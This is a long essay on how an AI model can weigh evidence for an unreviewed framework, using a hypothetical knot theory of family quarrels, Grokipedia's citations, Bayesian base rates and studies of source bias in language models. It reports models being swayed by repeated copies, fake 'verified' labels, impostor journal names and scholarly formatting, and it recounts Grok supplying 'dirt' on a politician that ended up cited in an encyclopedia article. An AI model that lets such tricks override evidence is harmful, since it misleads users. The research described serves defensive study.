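Critics object that rules like these favor subjects that already get a lot of coverage. Two equally good frameworks can be treated very differently if one comes from a discipline with forty journals and the other from a trade whose members learn by word of mouth, or from a country whose newspapers rarely cover such frameworks.

Wikipedia's rules partly answer this objection. Under the notability guideline, sources can be in any language and don't have to be online, and editors should consider existing sources even if nobody has cited them yet. Under the fringe guideline, editors also recognise that some subjects have no academic specialism of their own, but they may not use Wikipedia to counter systemic bias in institutions such as academia.

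That refusal makes sense for an encyclopedia. Editors who tried to compensate for neglect would have to guess which neglected ideas deserved better, and most people whose theories are ignored believe that theirs do. But the objection still accurately describes what happens. Permission to cite a Tamil-language newspaper doesn't help if no such newspaper has written about the framework.

Before reporting that a framework has no independent coverage, an assistant should search in the author's language and in the publications of the author's trade. It should then say where it looked. "I found no independent coverage in English or Tamil" is more informative than "there is no independent coverage", and much more likely to be true.

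### Grokipedia

Elon Musk launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia, on 27 October 2025. His company's language model, Grok, writes its articles or adapts them from Wikipedia, so the site gives a rough indication of what happens when a model compiles reference articles under looser rules on sources. In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) compared 883,858 Grokipedia articles, nearly all of those available at launch, with the Wikipedia articles of the same titles.

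| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to sources that Wikipedia's editors consider generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to sources they consider generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing at least one source they have blacklisted | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Citations to sites scoring at least 0.6 out of 1 in outside ratings | 27.4% | 21.3% |

Wikipedia has an advantage in the first three rows because its own editors drew up the list. The outside ratings, which other researchers compiled from expert assessments of news sites, show the same pattern. Neither set of ratings covers most of the citations. Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, though he did this study independently. Grokipedia did better in one respect, with academic sites making up 19 of its 100 most-cited sites, compared with two of Wikipedia's. The figures describe Grokipedia's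 launch version. Its site map listed 5.9 million pages by summer 2026, according to a Lawfare article that Mike Masnick (2026) quotes on Techdirt, so the proportions may have changed.

Grokipedia's treatment of self-published material is more relevant to frameworks. Triedman and Mantzarlis found one article that cited its subject's own X account 99 times, the kind of dependence Wikipedia's fifth condition is meant to prevent. In the Tech Policy Press essay *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again*, the writer asked Grok how it ranks sources, and its answer favoured primary, self-published and official ones on most topics. A model's account of its own workings is weak evidence, as the writer acknowledges, but Grok's answer fits the citations.

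Shared names have caused errors too. *LLMpedia* (2026) documents a Grokipedia article that confused a politician with a basketball player, and another that the paper traces to three different people. Titles can also change an idea's apparent standing. Prospect notes that Grokipedia has an article on the "Great Replacement theory", while Wikipedia's title uses "conspiracy theory".

Readers of Wikipedia can use citations, edit histories and discussions to see how editors chose sources and handled disagreements between them. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) point out in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* that Grokipedia makes these decisions while generating the text, so readers see only the result. A chatbot's answer has the same problem, so an assistant has to tell the user which statements come from the framework's author and which come from someone else.

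An assistant need not ignore obscure pages. *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) also credits Grokipedia with showing that AI is good at finding details in obscure parts of the internet. An assistant asked about Tarrant needs that ability, but the difficult part is counting what it finds.

Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 citations to publicly shared conversations with Grok. In one, a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister. A claim from the reply appeared in the first section of Verhofstadt's Grokipedia article, which cited the conversation. Tarrant could get a similar result without meaning to. If she asks a chatbot to explain her knot theory and posts the explanation, the next model that searches for the theory finds what looks like a second source. Under the notability test, the explanation is still Tarrant's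 own material, and an assistant should treat it that way.

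## Working out how well an unreviewed framework is supported

Wikipedia's editors count independent sources, which measures how much attention a framework has had. An assistant also has to judge whether the framework's claims are sound, often without any reviews. It helps to break the framework into parts first.

### Splitting a framework into parts

Joan Tarrant's invented knot theory, which treats family quarrels as knots, contains several kinds of statement:

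| Part | Tarrant's version | Status before the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed result, reported correctly | Only one mathematical knot has exactly three crossings, counting mirror images as one | Accepted |
| Borrowed result, reported wrongly | Only one has exactly five | Rejected, since tables of knots list two |
| New definition | A crossing is a place where two grievances depend on each other | Neither true nor false; nobody has examined whether it is usable |
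| Testable claim | The number of crossings predicts the number of sessions | Not examined |
| Untestable claim | Every quarrel contains a knot, though some lie too deep to find | Not examined, and no test could settle it |

A definition can be useless even though it can't be false. If two mediators listen to the same family and one counts three crossings while the other counts nine, the prediction about sessions has no fixed meaning and isn't yet worth testing.

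It is more accurate for an assistant to call Tarrant's claim about knots "untestable" than "untested", which implies that someone might test it later. A mediator who looks for a knot and doesn't find one can't count that against the claim, because the knot may be too deep. Calling the claim untestable still allows for people who find the idea useful as a metaphor.

The link between the borrowed result and the new subject is the easiest part to miss. Mathematicians have proved theorems about closed loops in space, but none of them supports Tarrant's own claim that quarrels behave like closed loops. If an assistant writes that her method "builds on established results in knot theory", it makes the whole framework seem as well supported as the entry in the table's first row.

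### Four kinds of status

An assistant can sort each part by what independent experts have done with it:

- A claim is accepted if independent experts rely on it. The evidence is in textbooks, review articles, repeated tests by unconnected groups or, in mathematics, a proof that others have checked.
- A claim is contested if independent experts have examined it and disagree. The evidence is published argument on both sides. An author who disagrees with every expert who has replied does not make a claim contested.
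- A claim is rejected if independent experts have examined it and found against it, and none still defends it with evidence. Failed tests and published refutations show this. So does an accepted result that contradicts the claim, even if the experts behind that result have never heard of the framework.
- A claim is not examined if no independent expert has assessed it.

The last two are easy to confuse, and confusing them is harmful. "I found no independent assessment" describes an assistant's search, while "Experts reject it" describes something experts did. To infer the second from the first, an assistant would have to assume that its search missed nothing and that the experts kept quiet because they disapproved, but most experts who have said nothing about Tarrant have never heard of her.

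If the assistant itself finds a mistake, like the one about five crossings, it shouldn't tell the user that mathematicians have rejected Tarrant's book.

Some evidence falls between two labels. The trial of Tarrant's method went against her prediction, but only one group ran it, so "rejected by experts" would overstate the result. The assistant can describe the evidence instead: "The only independent test I found, on 200 families, showed no link."

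### Evidence that a non-expert can gather

The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree about something that the layperson can't judge. He lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- how many other experts agree with each side
- what other experts think of the two people's competence, including their formal credentials
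- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

His layperson compares two rivals, but someone asking about an unexamined framework usually has only one author to assess, so part of the list is hard to apply.

Arguments lose the most value as evidence when a framework hasn't been reviewed. Goldman thinks that a layperson can seldom assess an expert's premises directly, but may learn something by watching a debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, the first probably knows more. This can't help with Tarrant, because she has never had a critic. An assistant is better placed than Goldman's layperson because it can check some of the premises itself, as with the table of knots. It should say that the check is its own, since users may otherwise take it for an expert's.

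Agreement is easy to search for and easy to misread. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show when a second believer adds anything. Say X already believes a claim, and then Y turns out to believe it too. Y's belief multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is true) / P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is false)

Suppose one of Tarrant's trainees repeats 80% of what she says, whether it is true or false. The ratio is 0.8/0.8, or 1, so the trainee's blog post adds no support, and neither would posts from 300 more trainees like that. Suppose another mediator would come to agree with her 60% of the time if she is right but only 20% of the time if she is wrong. That ratio is 3, so this mediator's agreement adds some support. According to Goldman, a person can gain this sort of independence by running their own experiment, or by looking hard for flaws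 in the first person's reasons before agreeing.

The same arithmetic applies to critics. Ten articles that repeat one dismissive review amount to one objection.

Another philosopher, John Pollock, suggested to Goldman that people could treat experts' opinions as independent unless they had a reason not to. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same area have very often learned from the same third person. His caution applies to small frameworks, where most people who write about the ideas learned them from the author.

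Credentials are also easy to find. Goldman treats a degree or licence as a form of agreement by those who award it that its holder has mastered a field's methods and basic facts. Tarrant's years as a mediator are evidence that she knows how mediation works, but not evidence about crossings, which nobody who certified her considered.

Goldman thinks interests are among the easiest things for a layperson to discover, and a page selling courses is easy to spot. He cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have picked better drugs to test, so the gap doesn't prove distortion. It is still a good reason to give less weight to success rates that Tarrant reports herself, though not a reason to think she is wrong.

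Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence. Almost nobody today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. Tarrant's prediction can be checked in the same way. She could post the number of crossings for each new family before the first session, and a year later anyone could count the sessions. An assistant should look for dated predictions like these, including the ones that failed. Testimonials from happy families don't count, since Tarrant chose which ones to print.

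These tests take some expertise to use well. Someone new to mediation can't easily tell a respected journal from one that publishes anything it receives, or a fair critic from a competitor. This is another reason for an assistant to give the user the evidence along with the label.

### What the lack of review shows

Lack of review does count against a framework, and Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that people publish 10,000 frameworks, and that the central claim is sound in 1 out of 50. That makes 200 sound frameworks and 9,800 unsound ones. Suppose also that 30% of the sound ones and 90% of the unsound ones stay unreviewed:

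- sound and unreviewed: 0.30 × 200 = 60
- unsound and unreviewed: 0.90 × 9,800 = 8,820

Of the 8,880 unreviewed frameworks, 60 are sound, which is about 0.7%.

Suppose an independent group now tests each framework's central claim, and the test supports a sound claim 80% of the time and an unsound one 4% of the time. A sound claim is then twenty times more likely to pass. About 48 sound frameworks and 353 unsound ones pass, so the chance that a passing framework is sound rises to 12%, which makes its claim much more believable but still probably wrong.

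Every input is a guess, and some matter more than others:

| Change to the inputs | Unreviewed | Unreviewed, then confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 12% |
| 1 in 5 frameworks is sound | 7.7% | 63% |
| 1 in 500 is sound | 0.07% | 1.3% |
| 60% of sound frameworks stay unreviewed | 1.3% | 21% |
| A confirmation is only 5 times likelier if the claim is sound | 0.7% | 3.3% |

The final chance is low mainly because the starting estimate was low. It was only 2% before accounting for the lack of review, which cut it to about a third of that. A modest claim, such as that families settle faster if they list their grievances first, should start much higher than a claim to have found the hidden law of all quarrels. An assistant also has to avoid counting the same fact twice. If it chose 2% by thinking of unreviewed theories on personal websites, it has already allowed for the lack of review.

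A poor search also makes finding no reviews weaker evidence that a framework is unsound. If the assistant misses half of the existing reviews, it will find none for 65% of sound frameworks and 95% of unsound ones. A framework for which it finds no reviews then has a 1.4% chance of being sound, rather than 0.7%.

The factor of twenty depends on who runs the test. If Tarrant's trainees ran it, they might report success 90% of the time when her claim is right and 60% when it is wrong. A reported success would then be only 1.5 times as likely if the claim is right as if it is wrong, and would raise the claim's probability from 0.7% to about 1%.

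An assistant shouldn't quote 0.7% to a user as though somebody had measured it. If nobody has examined a claim, the assistant should still describe it as unexamined, even when it is very probably wrong.

### Skipping peer review and passing it

On the same guesses, 70% of sound frameworks and 10% of unsound ones pass review, which gives 140 sound frameworks and 980 unsound ones. Review therefore raises the chance that a framework is sound from 2% to 12.5%, but seven out of eight that pass are still unsound. Real journals may do better or worse. The Lancet published Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism in 1998 and didn't retract it until 2010, and an invented disease has also appeared in a journal.

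Publication in a journal that accepts nearly everything doesn't indicate whether a paper is sound, because sound and unsound papers are accepted at about the same rate. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that publication in Frontiers of Computer Science now means no more than a posting on viXra, a preprint site with very little screening. He would rather have authors post their work online and let "experts who care" filter it.

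That kind of filtering has worked in mathematics. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture as preprints in 2002 and 2003 and never sent them to a journal. Other mathematicians spent several years working through them and then accepted the proof.

Experts who care about a result and read it carefully can also miss errors. In 2008 and 2009, Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about polynomials. It implies that, for yes-or-no questions about most inputs, a quantum computer can't get by with vastly fewer looks at the data than an ordinary one. Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein posted a 19-page proof in 2019. Aaronson, one of the people best placed to judge it, recounts in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that he announced the proof before studying it, then read it from start to finish, taking some standard facts on trust, and wrote "It's great!" Paata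 Ivanishvili then found what looked like a fatal flaw in one lemma, and Keller and Klein retracted the preprint.

Experts had rejected the proof, but after the retraction the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture was as open as before. An assistant should also judge a framework's claims separately from the arguments for them, since a bad argument for a claim doesn't make the claim false. The conjecture turned out to be true. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) presents a proof found by instances of an unreleased Anthropic model, running in a system that Turturean built at the company Physical Superintelligence. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language, has verified the main theorem and the conjecture in its original form.

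A computer-checked proof can gain acceptance without being published in a journal. Four specialists also worked to understand the argument and wrote their own account of it, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), which they don't intend to publish in a journal or at a conference. An assistant that assumed a result was unproven because it had no peer-reviewed publication would be wrong about this theorem.

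A computer can verify a proof before anyone understands it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, some with Lean certificates. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Shtetl-Optimized* that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. Henry Yuen had worked for years on one of the problems that OpenAI's models solved. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he wrote that he had presumed the proof was correct before studying it, partly because he had heard that there was a Lean version. That is a reasonable way to treat a certificate. For a recent result, an assistant can report that a computer has checked the proof and say whether specialists have worked through it yet.

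Few frameworks can be supported by a proof in Lean, because Lean checks only that a conclusion follows from the given definitions and assumptions. Tarrant could define a crossing in Lean and prove a theorem about adding crossings together, but the resulting certificate, though valid, would provide no evidence about families.

### AI-written preprints

AI has also made it much easier to produce something that looks like research. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that monthly submissions to arXiv, a preprint repository with volunteer moderators but no peer review, rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026.

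The physicist Contaldi (2026), in *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, found that submissions outside computer science grew at about their usual rate until late 2025, then jumped after companies released models that could work for long stretches on their own. Mathematics papers without a computer science listing went from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later. Single-author mathematics papers rose by 70% between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. The timing is consistent with an effect of AI but doesn't prove one, and Contaldi stresses that submission counts can't show which papers used AI or whether they were any good.

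So the base rate has probably changed, but nobody knows in which direction. At the earlier rate of 1 in 50, 1,000 frameworks would include 20 sound ones. If AI doubles the total to 2,000 and only 5 of the extra 1,000 are sound, the rate falls to 1 in 80, and the chance that an unreviewed framework is sound drops from 0.7% to 0.4%. If 40 of them are sound, the rate rises to 3 in 100, and the chance goes up to 1%. A fall seems more likely for theories on personal websites, where an author can ask a chatbot to expand a hunch into fifty pages in an afternoon. arXiv's figures cover scientific papers, so they are only an indirect guide to frameworks like Tarrant's.

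Equations, statistics and a long list of references used to be evidence that someone had spent months on a problem. Contaldi used an AI agent to collect the data, run the analysis and draft the paper, and had a complete draft in about 3.75 hours. He estimates that a comparable analysis would otherwise have taken at least a working week. An assistant should therefore give a framework little credit for a polished manuscript.

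Signs of AI writing can't pick out bad frameworks either, because they appear in most papers in at least one established science. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) estimates that 87% of astronomy papers from the first half of 2026 show traces of a language model, including papers whose authors used one only to fix the grammar of a single section.

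Repositories have mostly responded by limiting volume. In 2025, arXiv began requiring review articles and position papers in computer science to pass peer review elsewhere first. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) found that review articles contained a higher proportion of AI-generated text, but that the vast majority of AI-generated manuscripts were other papers, because there were far more of those.

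Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has also limited each submitter to two new papers a month, a rule that Boboris calls a stopgap. Contaldi expected it to have little effect, because two-thirds of the growth in mathematics came from more authors rather than a few prolific ones. Submissions rose again in October, to 42,000, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

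Avasthi (2026), in the blog post *arXiv Is Killing Itself So AI Doesn't Have To*, objects that arXiv's two-paper cap makes the amount of science entering the record depend on moderators' free time rather than on how much science people are doing. Moderators need some way to get through the queue, but if the objection is right, some sound work will end up on personal websites because its authors had reached the cap.

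Journals are receiving the same flood of papers, and Contaldi doubts that peer review can keep up if other fields follow mathematics. More sound work would then go unreviewed. If the unreviewed share of sound work rose from 30% to 60%, as in the table, lack of review would cut the odds that a framework is sound by a third, rather than by two-thirds as it does now.

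## How people and models weigh sources

Checking a framework claim by claim takes time, so readers often judge it by who is making the claims and how scientific they sound. Language models take similar shortcuts when they answer from retrieved pages. An assistant therefore has to guard against misjudging the framework itself and against describing it accurately but in a way that leads the user to misjudge it.

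### Who says it

In *The influence of source credibility on communication effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students articles on topical questions, such as whether anyone could build an atomic submarine. Some students saw an article attributed to a source that most of them trusted, while others saw the same article attributed to one that most of them distrusted. For the submarine article, the source was either the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Right after reading, a net 23% of students who trusted the source had moved toward the article's position, compared with 6.6% of those who didn't. Four weeks later, the figures were about 12% and 14%. The students still remembered the content but no longer connected it with its source.

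Psychologists use the term "sleeper effect" for cases where a message from a distrusted source becomes more persuasive over time. In many of the early experiments, messages from trusted sources became less persuasive, but those from distrusted sources didn't clearly become more so. The encyclopedia entry *Sleeper Effects* describes a 2004 synthesis that found the effect to be reliable under some conditions, such as when people think hard about a message as they receive it. Someone who spends an hour asking an assistant about a framework is probably thinking hard about the answers. If the assistant mentions only once, at the start, that all its information comes from the framework's author, the user may remember the claims and forget the warning.

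In 2004, Chanthika Pornpitakpan reviewed five decades of research on source credibility. Credible sources were generally more persuasive, but credibility mattered less when people learned who the source was only after the message. An assistant should therefore name Joan Tarrant before it states her claims about family quarrels.

In a 1999 paper on why people believe computers, B. J. Fogg and Hsiang Tseng distinguished presumed credibility from reputed credibility. Presumed credibility comes from general assumptions about a kind of source, for example that government agencies get dates right. Reputed credibility comes from what third parties say about a particular source. Tarrant gains some presumed credibility by calling her framework knot theory, because people assume that something with that name belongs to mathematics. She has very little reputed credibility, because hardly anyone independent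 has written about her.

### Lateral reading

Lateral reading means checking what others say about a source before reading it closely. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford University described the practice after watching ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 undergraduates judge websites. One task involved two organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the main professional body for children's doctors in the United States, with more than 60,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians is a much smaller group that broke away from it in 2002.

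Both organisations have professional-looking websites. The fact-checkers soon left the College's site and searched for its name in new browser tabs. All ten judged the Academy more reliable, compared with only half of the historians and a fifth of the students. Most of the historians and students stayed on the two sites and read what each organisation said about itself.

An assistant with a search tool can read laterally in seconds. Before it summarises Tarrant's website, it should search for her name with words like "trial", "review" and "criticism". If nobody else has written about her, the assistant will at least know that everything it is about to summarise comes from her.

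### Borrowed science

In 2008, the psychologist Deena Skolnick Weisberg and colleagues tested how irrelevant brain science affects people's judgement of an explanation. Participants read about psychological findings, such as the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. Each finding came with either a good or a circular explanation, and some versions also mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobes without explaining anything further.

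Participants rated the explanations from −3 to +3. Among 81 people without training in neuroscience, the irrelevant material raised the average rating of the bad explanations from −0.73 to 0.16 and hardly changed the rating of the good ones. It also impressed students taking a neuroscience course, but not experts, who gave good explanations lower ratings for including it.

Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues replicated the effect in 2015, this time for good explanations as well as bad ones. They found that adding a picture of a brain made no further difference. In 2016, Emily Hopkins and colleagues found a similar effect in other sciences. People preferred explanations that mentioned a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of biology, even when the mention was irrelevant.

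In a 2012 experiment, Kimmo Eriksson showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two published papers, one in anthropology and one in sociology. To one of the abstracts he added a meaningless sentence containing an equation from an unrelated paper. About 62% of those with degrees in the humanities or social sciences rated the abstract with the equation higher, compared with about 46% of those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology. This was a single online experiment with two abstracts, so the percentages are rough.

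These experiments changed the sentences in a text, but Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau looked more closely at the effect of names. They studied 95 companies that switched to internet-style names in 1998 and 1999. Over the ten days around the announcement, the companies' shares beat the market by about 74%, and companies that did little business online gained about as much as the others. Some investors may have been betting on other people's enthusiasm, so this doesn't prove that they treated the names as evidence about the companies.

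Tarrant's knot diagrams could likewise impress a reader who never studied mathematics. An assistant can test its draft by replacing the borrowed terms with plain ones. "The family has five crossings, so the knot is complex" becomes "The family has five pairs of linked grievances, so the quarrel is complicated", which says the same thing but is much less impressive.

### How models rank sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They wrote 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings, events and other subjects. The tables in each pair gave different but plausible values for one detail, such as a date of birth. Because the subjects were fictional, the models couldn't choose between the tables from memory. The researchers attributed the tables to made-up government agencies, newspapers, social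 media accounts and private individuals.

They measured a model's source preference as

SP = P(A | C′) − P(A | C)

Prompt C contains tables A and B without sources, and prompt C′ is the same prompt with a source for each table. P(A | C) is the probability the model gives to table A's answer, scaled so that the probabilities of the two answers add up to 1. Suppose a model gives A's answer 55% without sources, and 75% when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media account. SP is then 75 − 55 = 20 percentage points in favour of the agency. Subtracting the 55% removes any preference for A that has nothing to do with its source. The researchers averaged SP over all the pairs. They showed each pair in both orders because models also tend to favour an answer based on its position.

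Overall, the models ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then individuals. Eleven of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media accounts. All 13 preferred a table with a source to one without. The models also favoured newspapers with more readers and accounts with more followers. Academic titles had only a weak effect on the models, although people tend to find speakers with titles more credible.

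Nothing in the tables showed which version was right, but when the models could choose "Can't be answered", nine of the 13 gave that option an average probability of less than 13%. Asking a model which source it considers more credible doesn't reliably predict its behaviour. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model's stated preference was the opposite of the one it had shown when answering questions.

### Repetition

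Schuster and colleagues also tested whether repetition could overcome this ranking. They set one table from a government agency against a conflicting table from social media, and presented the social media side in three ways:

| Social media side | Average shift toward its answer |
|---|---|
| Table shown twice, from two accounts | 33.9 points |
| Table shown once, naming both accounts | 6.2 points |
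| Table shown twice, from the same account | 30.0 points |

All 13 models came to prefer the social media answer whenever the table appeared twice. One account that repeated the table had nearly as much effect as two accounts that each gave it, and far more than two accounts whose shared table appeared only once.

Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Retraining worked better. The researchers trained a copy of one small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same probabilities when a table was repeated as the original model gave when it wasn't. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original source preferences. Nobody knows yet whether retraining would work as well on large models or real web pages.

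The models had to pick an answer without reasoning step by step, and they are all small or old by late-2026 standards, so current assistants may do better.

### Reputation and appearance

Schuster and colleagues made up their sources to keep real reputations out of the experiment, but Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) used real sources in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*. In one test, 12 models chose among three articles about each of 3,855 news events, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the choices shifted noticeably toward the articles that now carried the favoured names. Instructing the models not to favour any outlet did little to reduce the imbalance and sometimes made it worse.

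Some of these preferences are sensible. When the models recommended papers for a seminar, they chose those labelled as coming from the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time if the topic was health, but 19% if it was computer vision. But the models don't always recognise a source under another name. One model preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons when given its full name, and in 53% when given its X account name.

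Khan and colleagues warn that impostors could exploit this reliance on how a name looks. For example, if Tarrant founded a *Journal of Knot Theory and Families*, a model might rate it as more credible because its name resembles that of a mathematics journal, the *Journal of Knot Theory and Its Ramifications*. Nobody has tested a case like this.

The appearance of a page also seems to matter, although the evidence has changed. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models pairs of web passages with opposite answers to questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. Adding scientific references to a passage either did not change how often the models' answers matched it or made them match less often, while adding an opening line that said the text was about the question made them match much more often.

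Newer studies found that scholarly features do make models more likely to accept false claims. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) gave misleading material to AI research agents and measured how often they adopted the false conclusion. They did so 61.0% of the time when the material looked like a paper, 53.0% for a blog, 44.0% for a news article and 37.5% for a social media post. The gap between papers and social media posts was larger than the gap between high-authority and low-authority sources. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) found that including a citation, whether real or fabricated, led all seven models tested to make more errors. The tasks were too different to show that models have changed since 2024, but an assistant shouldn't assume that formatting has no effect on it.

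Developers can create the same problem with their own labels. In Kumar and Chopra's *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), seven of eight models had 45–88% of their previously correct answers overturned by a single note saying a verified source endorsed a wrong answer. A search tool that marks a page "verified" because the link works may lead the model to trust the page's content.

### Authority and evidence

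A respected source often has better evidence, which makes it hard to tell whether the source or the evidence persuaded a model. Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, varied the two separately. Four models rated 12 health claims on a seven-point scale, then rated each claim again after seeing a counterclaim. The counterclaim came from one of four sources, ranging from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and cited one of four kinds of evidence, ranging from a small pilot study to a replicated randomised trial.

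They measured how easily a model changed its mind with a score called trust elasticity:

TE = d × (s<sub>1</sub> − s<sub>0</sub>) / (a × e)

Here, s<sub>0</sub> and s<sub>1</sub> are the ratings before and after, a and e are the levels of authority and evidence from 1 to 4, and d is 1 or −1, chosen so that a move toward the counterclaim is positive. On clearly false claims, such as that 5G signals break apart human DNA, the models' average scores were between 0.02 and 0.26, which Qi and Lerman describe as immunity. But the formula makes some shifts look small. A two-point change after the World Health Organization cites a replicated trial scores only 2/16, or 0.125. When the World Health Organization was the source, the models' ratings of these false claims moved by one or two points on average.

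The scores were generally higher for claims that exaggerated something real or stated something reasonable in absolute terms. Many claims in self-published frameworks do one or the other. Tarrant's claim is an example if families with more linked grievances do take a little longer to settle.

The models also differed in how far authority could make up for weak evidence. When the evidence was weak, a more authoritative source produced a larger shift in about three-quarters of the comparisons for GPT-4o, but in only about a third for Llama 3.3. Neither model is recent, and the study covered only health claims.

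Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, included newer models and looked at track records. Two sources disagreed, and one had been right in seven of its last eight reports while the other had been right in four. The researchers then swapped the records to see whether the model's choice changed too:

| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping the records |
|---|---|---|
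| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

All four models could identify which source had the better record, but Qwen3.8-27B did not use this information when choosing an answer. So an assistant may correctly tell a user that Tarrant has no track record and still rely on her claims in the next paragraph.

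In two other Qwen models, restating the relevant facts about the sources next to the question and adding a rule for weighing them raised the effect of a swap from 1.0 to 64.4 points and from 4.6 to 65.0 points. This had little effect on a smaller model.

### One author on many sites

Suppose Tarrant posts her theory on her website, a blogging platform, a preprint server, two forums and a video channel. These six pages count as one source, as they would under Wikipedia's notability guideline. If a claim starts with a 50% chance of being true and each report about it has a 65% chance of being right, one supporting report makes the claim 65% likely to be true. Six independent supporting reports would make it 97.6% likely, but six copies of one report leave it at 65%.

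Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, came close to testing this situation. They showed models news reports containing false claims about invented people, so that the models had little besides the reports to go on. The table gives the share of false claims that each model accepted:

| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
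|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three different wordings from three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies from three outlets, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

The two smaller models accepted a claim far more often after copies from different outlets than after a single report. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted claims more readily when the wording varied, as it does when an author adapts a post for each site. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any claim after a single report.

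The note led Gemini 2.5 Pro to reject every false claim, but also every true one, even though the model had accepted most claims on the strength of one report. It treated "these are one source" as though it meant "this is false". An assistant that did this with Tarrant's pages would treat unexamined claims as if they had been rejected.

A model can also give one author too much weight even when no text is repeated. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) found that splitting the same content into too many records added 10 to 33 percentage points to its weight, and wrongly merging separate records removed 9 to 32. Twenty short pages by Tarrant could therefore count for more than one long page with the same content. But an assistant that merged the trial of her method with her own pages, because they all mention crossings, would give too little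 weight to the only independent evidence.

Counting each source once isn't always right. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much three agreeing reports from one source are worth when each is right 65% of the time. If their errors are independent, they are worth three independent reports. They are worth about 1.7 at a correlation of 0.3, about 1.3 at 0.6, and one if they are copies.

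When told to count each source once, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did so almost perfectly. This made the models' estimates less accurate when the reports' errors were independent, because they discarded real evidence. The same instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's estimates worse when the errors were independent but better when the reports were copies. Tarrant's pages are close to copies, since a mistake in her theory will appear on all of them.

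None of these studies tested a framework that a real author had posted on many sites, so the effect of such a framework on an assistant is an inference. A model that reads Tarrant's six pages will probably treat her claims as better supported than they are, especially if she has reworded them for each site and formatted one version as a paper. The risk is probably greatest for claims that appear nowhere else, because the model has nothing to compare them with. If her pages contradict a university's page about mathematical knots, the preference for institutions should lead the model to favor the university's page, but the repetition of her claims could still outweigh that preference.

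Developers can reduce this risk by grouping the retrieved pages by author before the model weighs them. Comparing wording can miss rewritten copies. Metales and colleagues' text-matching software linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to the originals, but none of the 200 articles that a language model had rewritten. Comparing names, dates and numbers caught 91% of those rewrites, but only 17% of the news articles that shared a source in the ordinary way. For a framework, bylines, account names and unusual terms such as "Tarrant knot" may be better clues to shared authorship, although critics may use those terms too. The assistant can then list Tarrant's six pages as one entry, noting that she wrote them all, and list the trial separately.

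## How an unreviewed document becomes a confident answer

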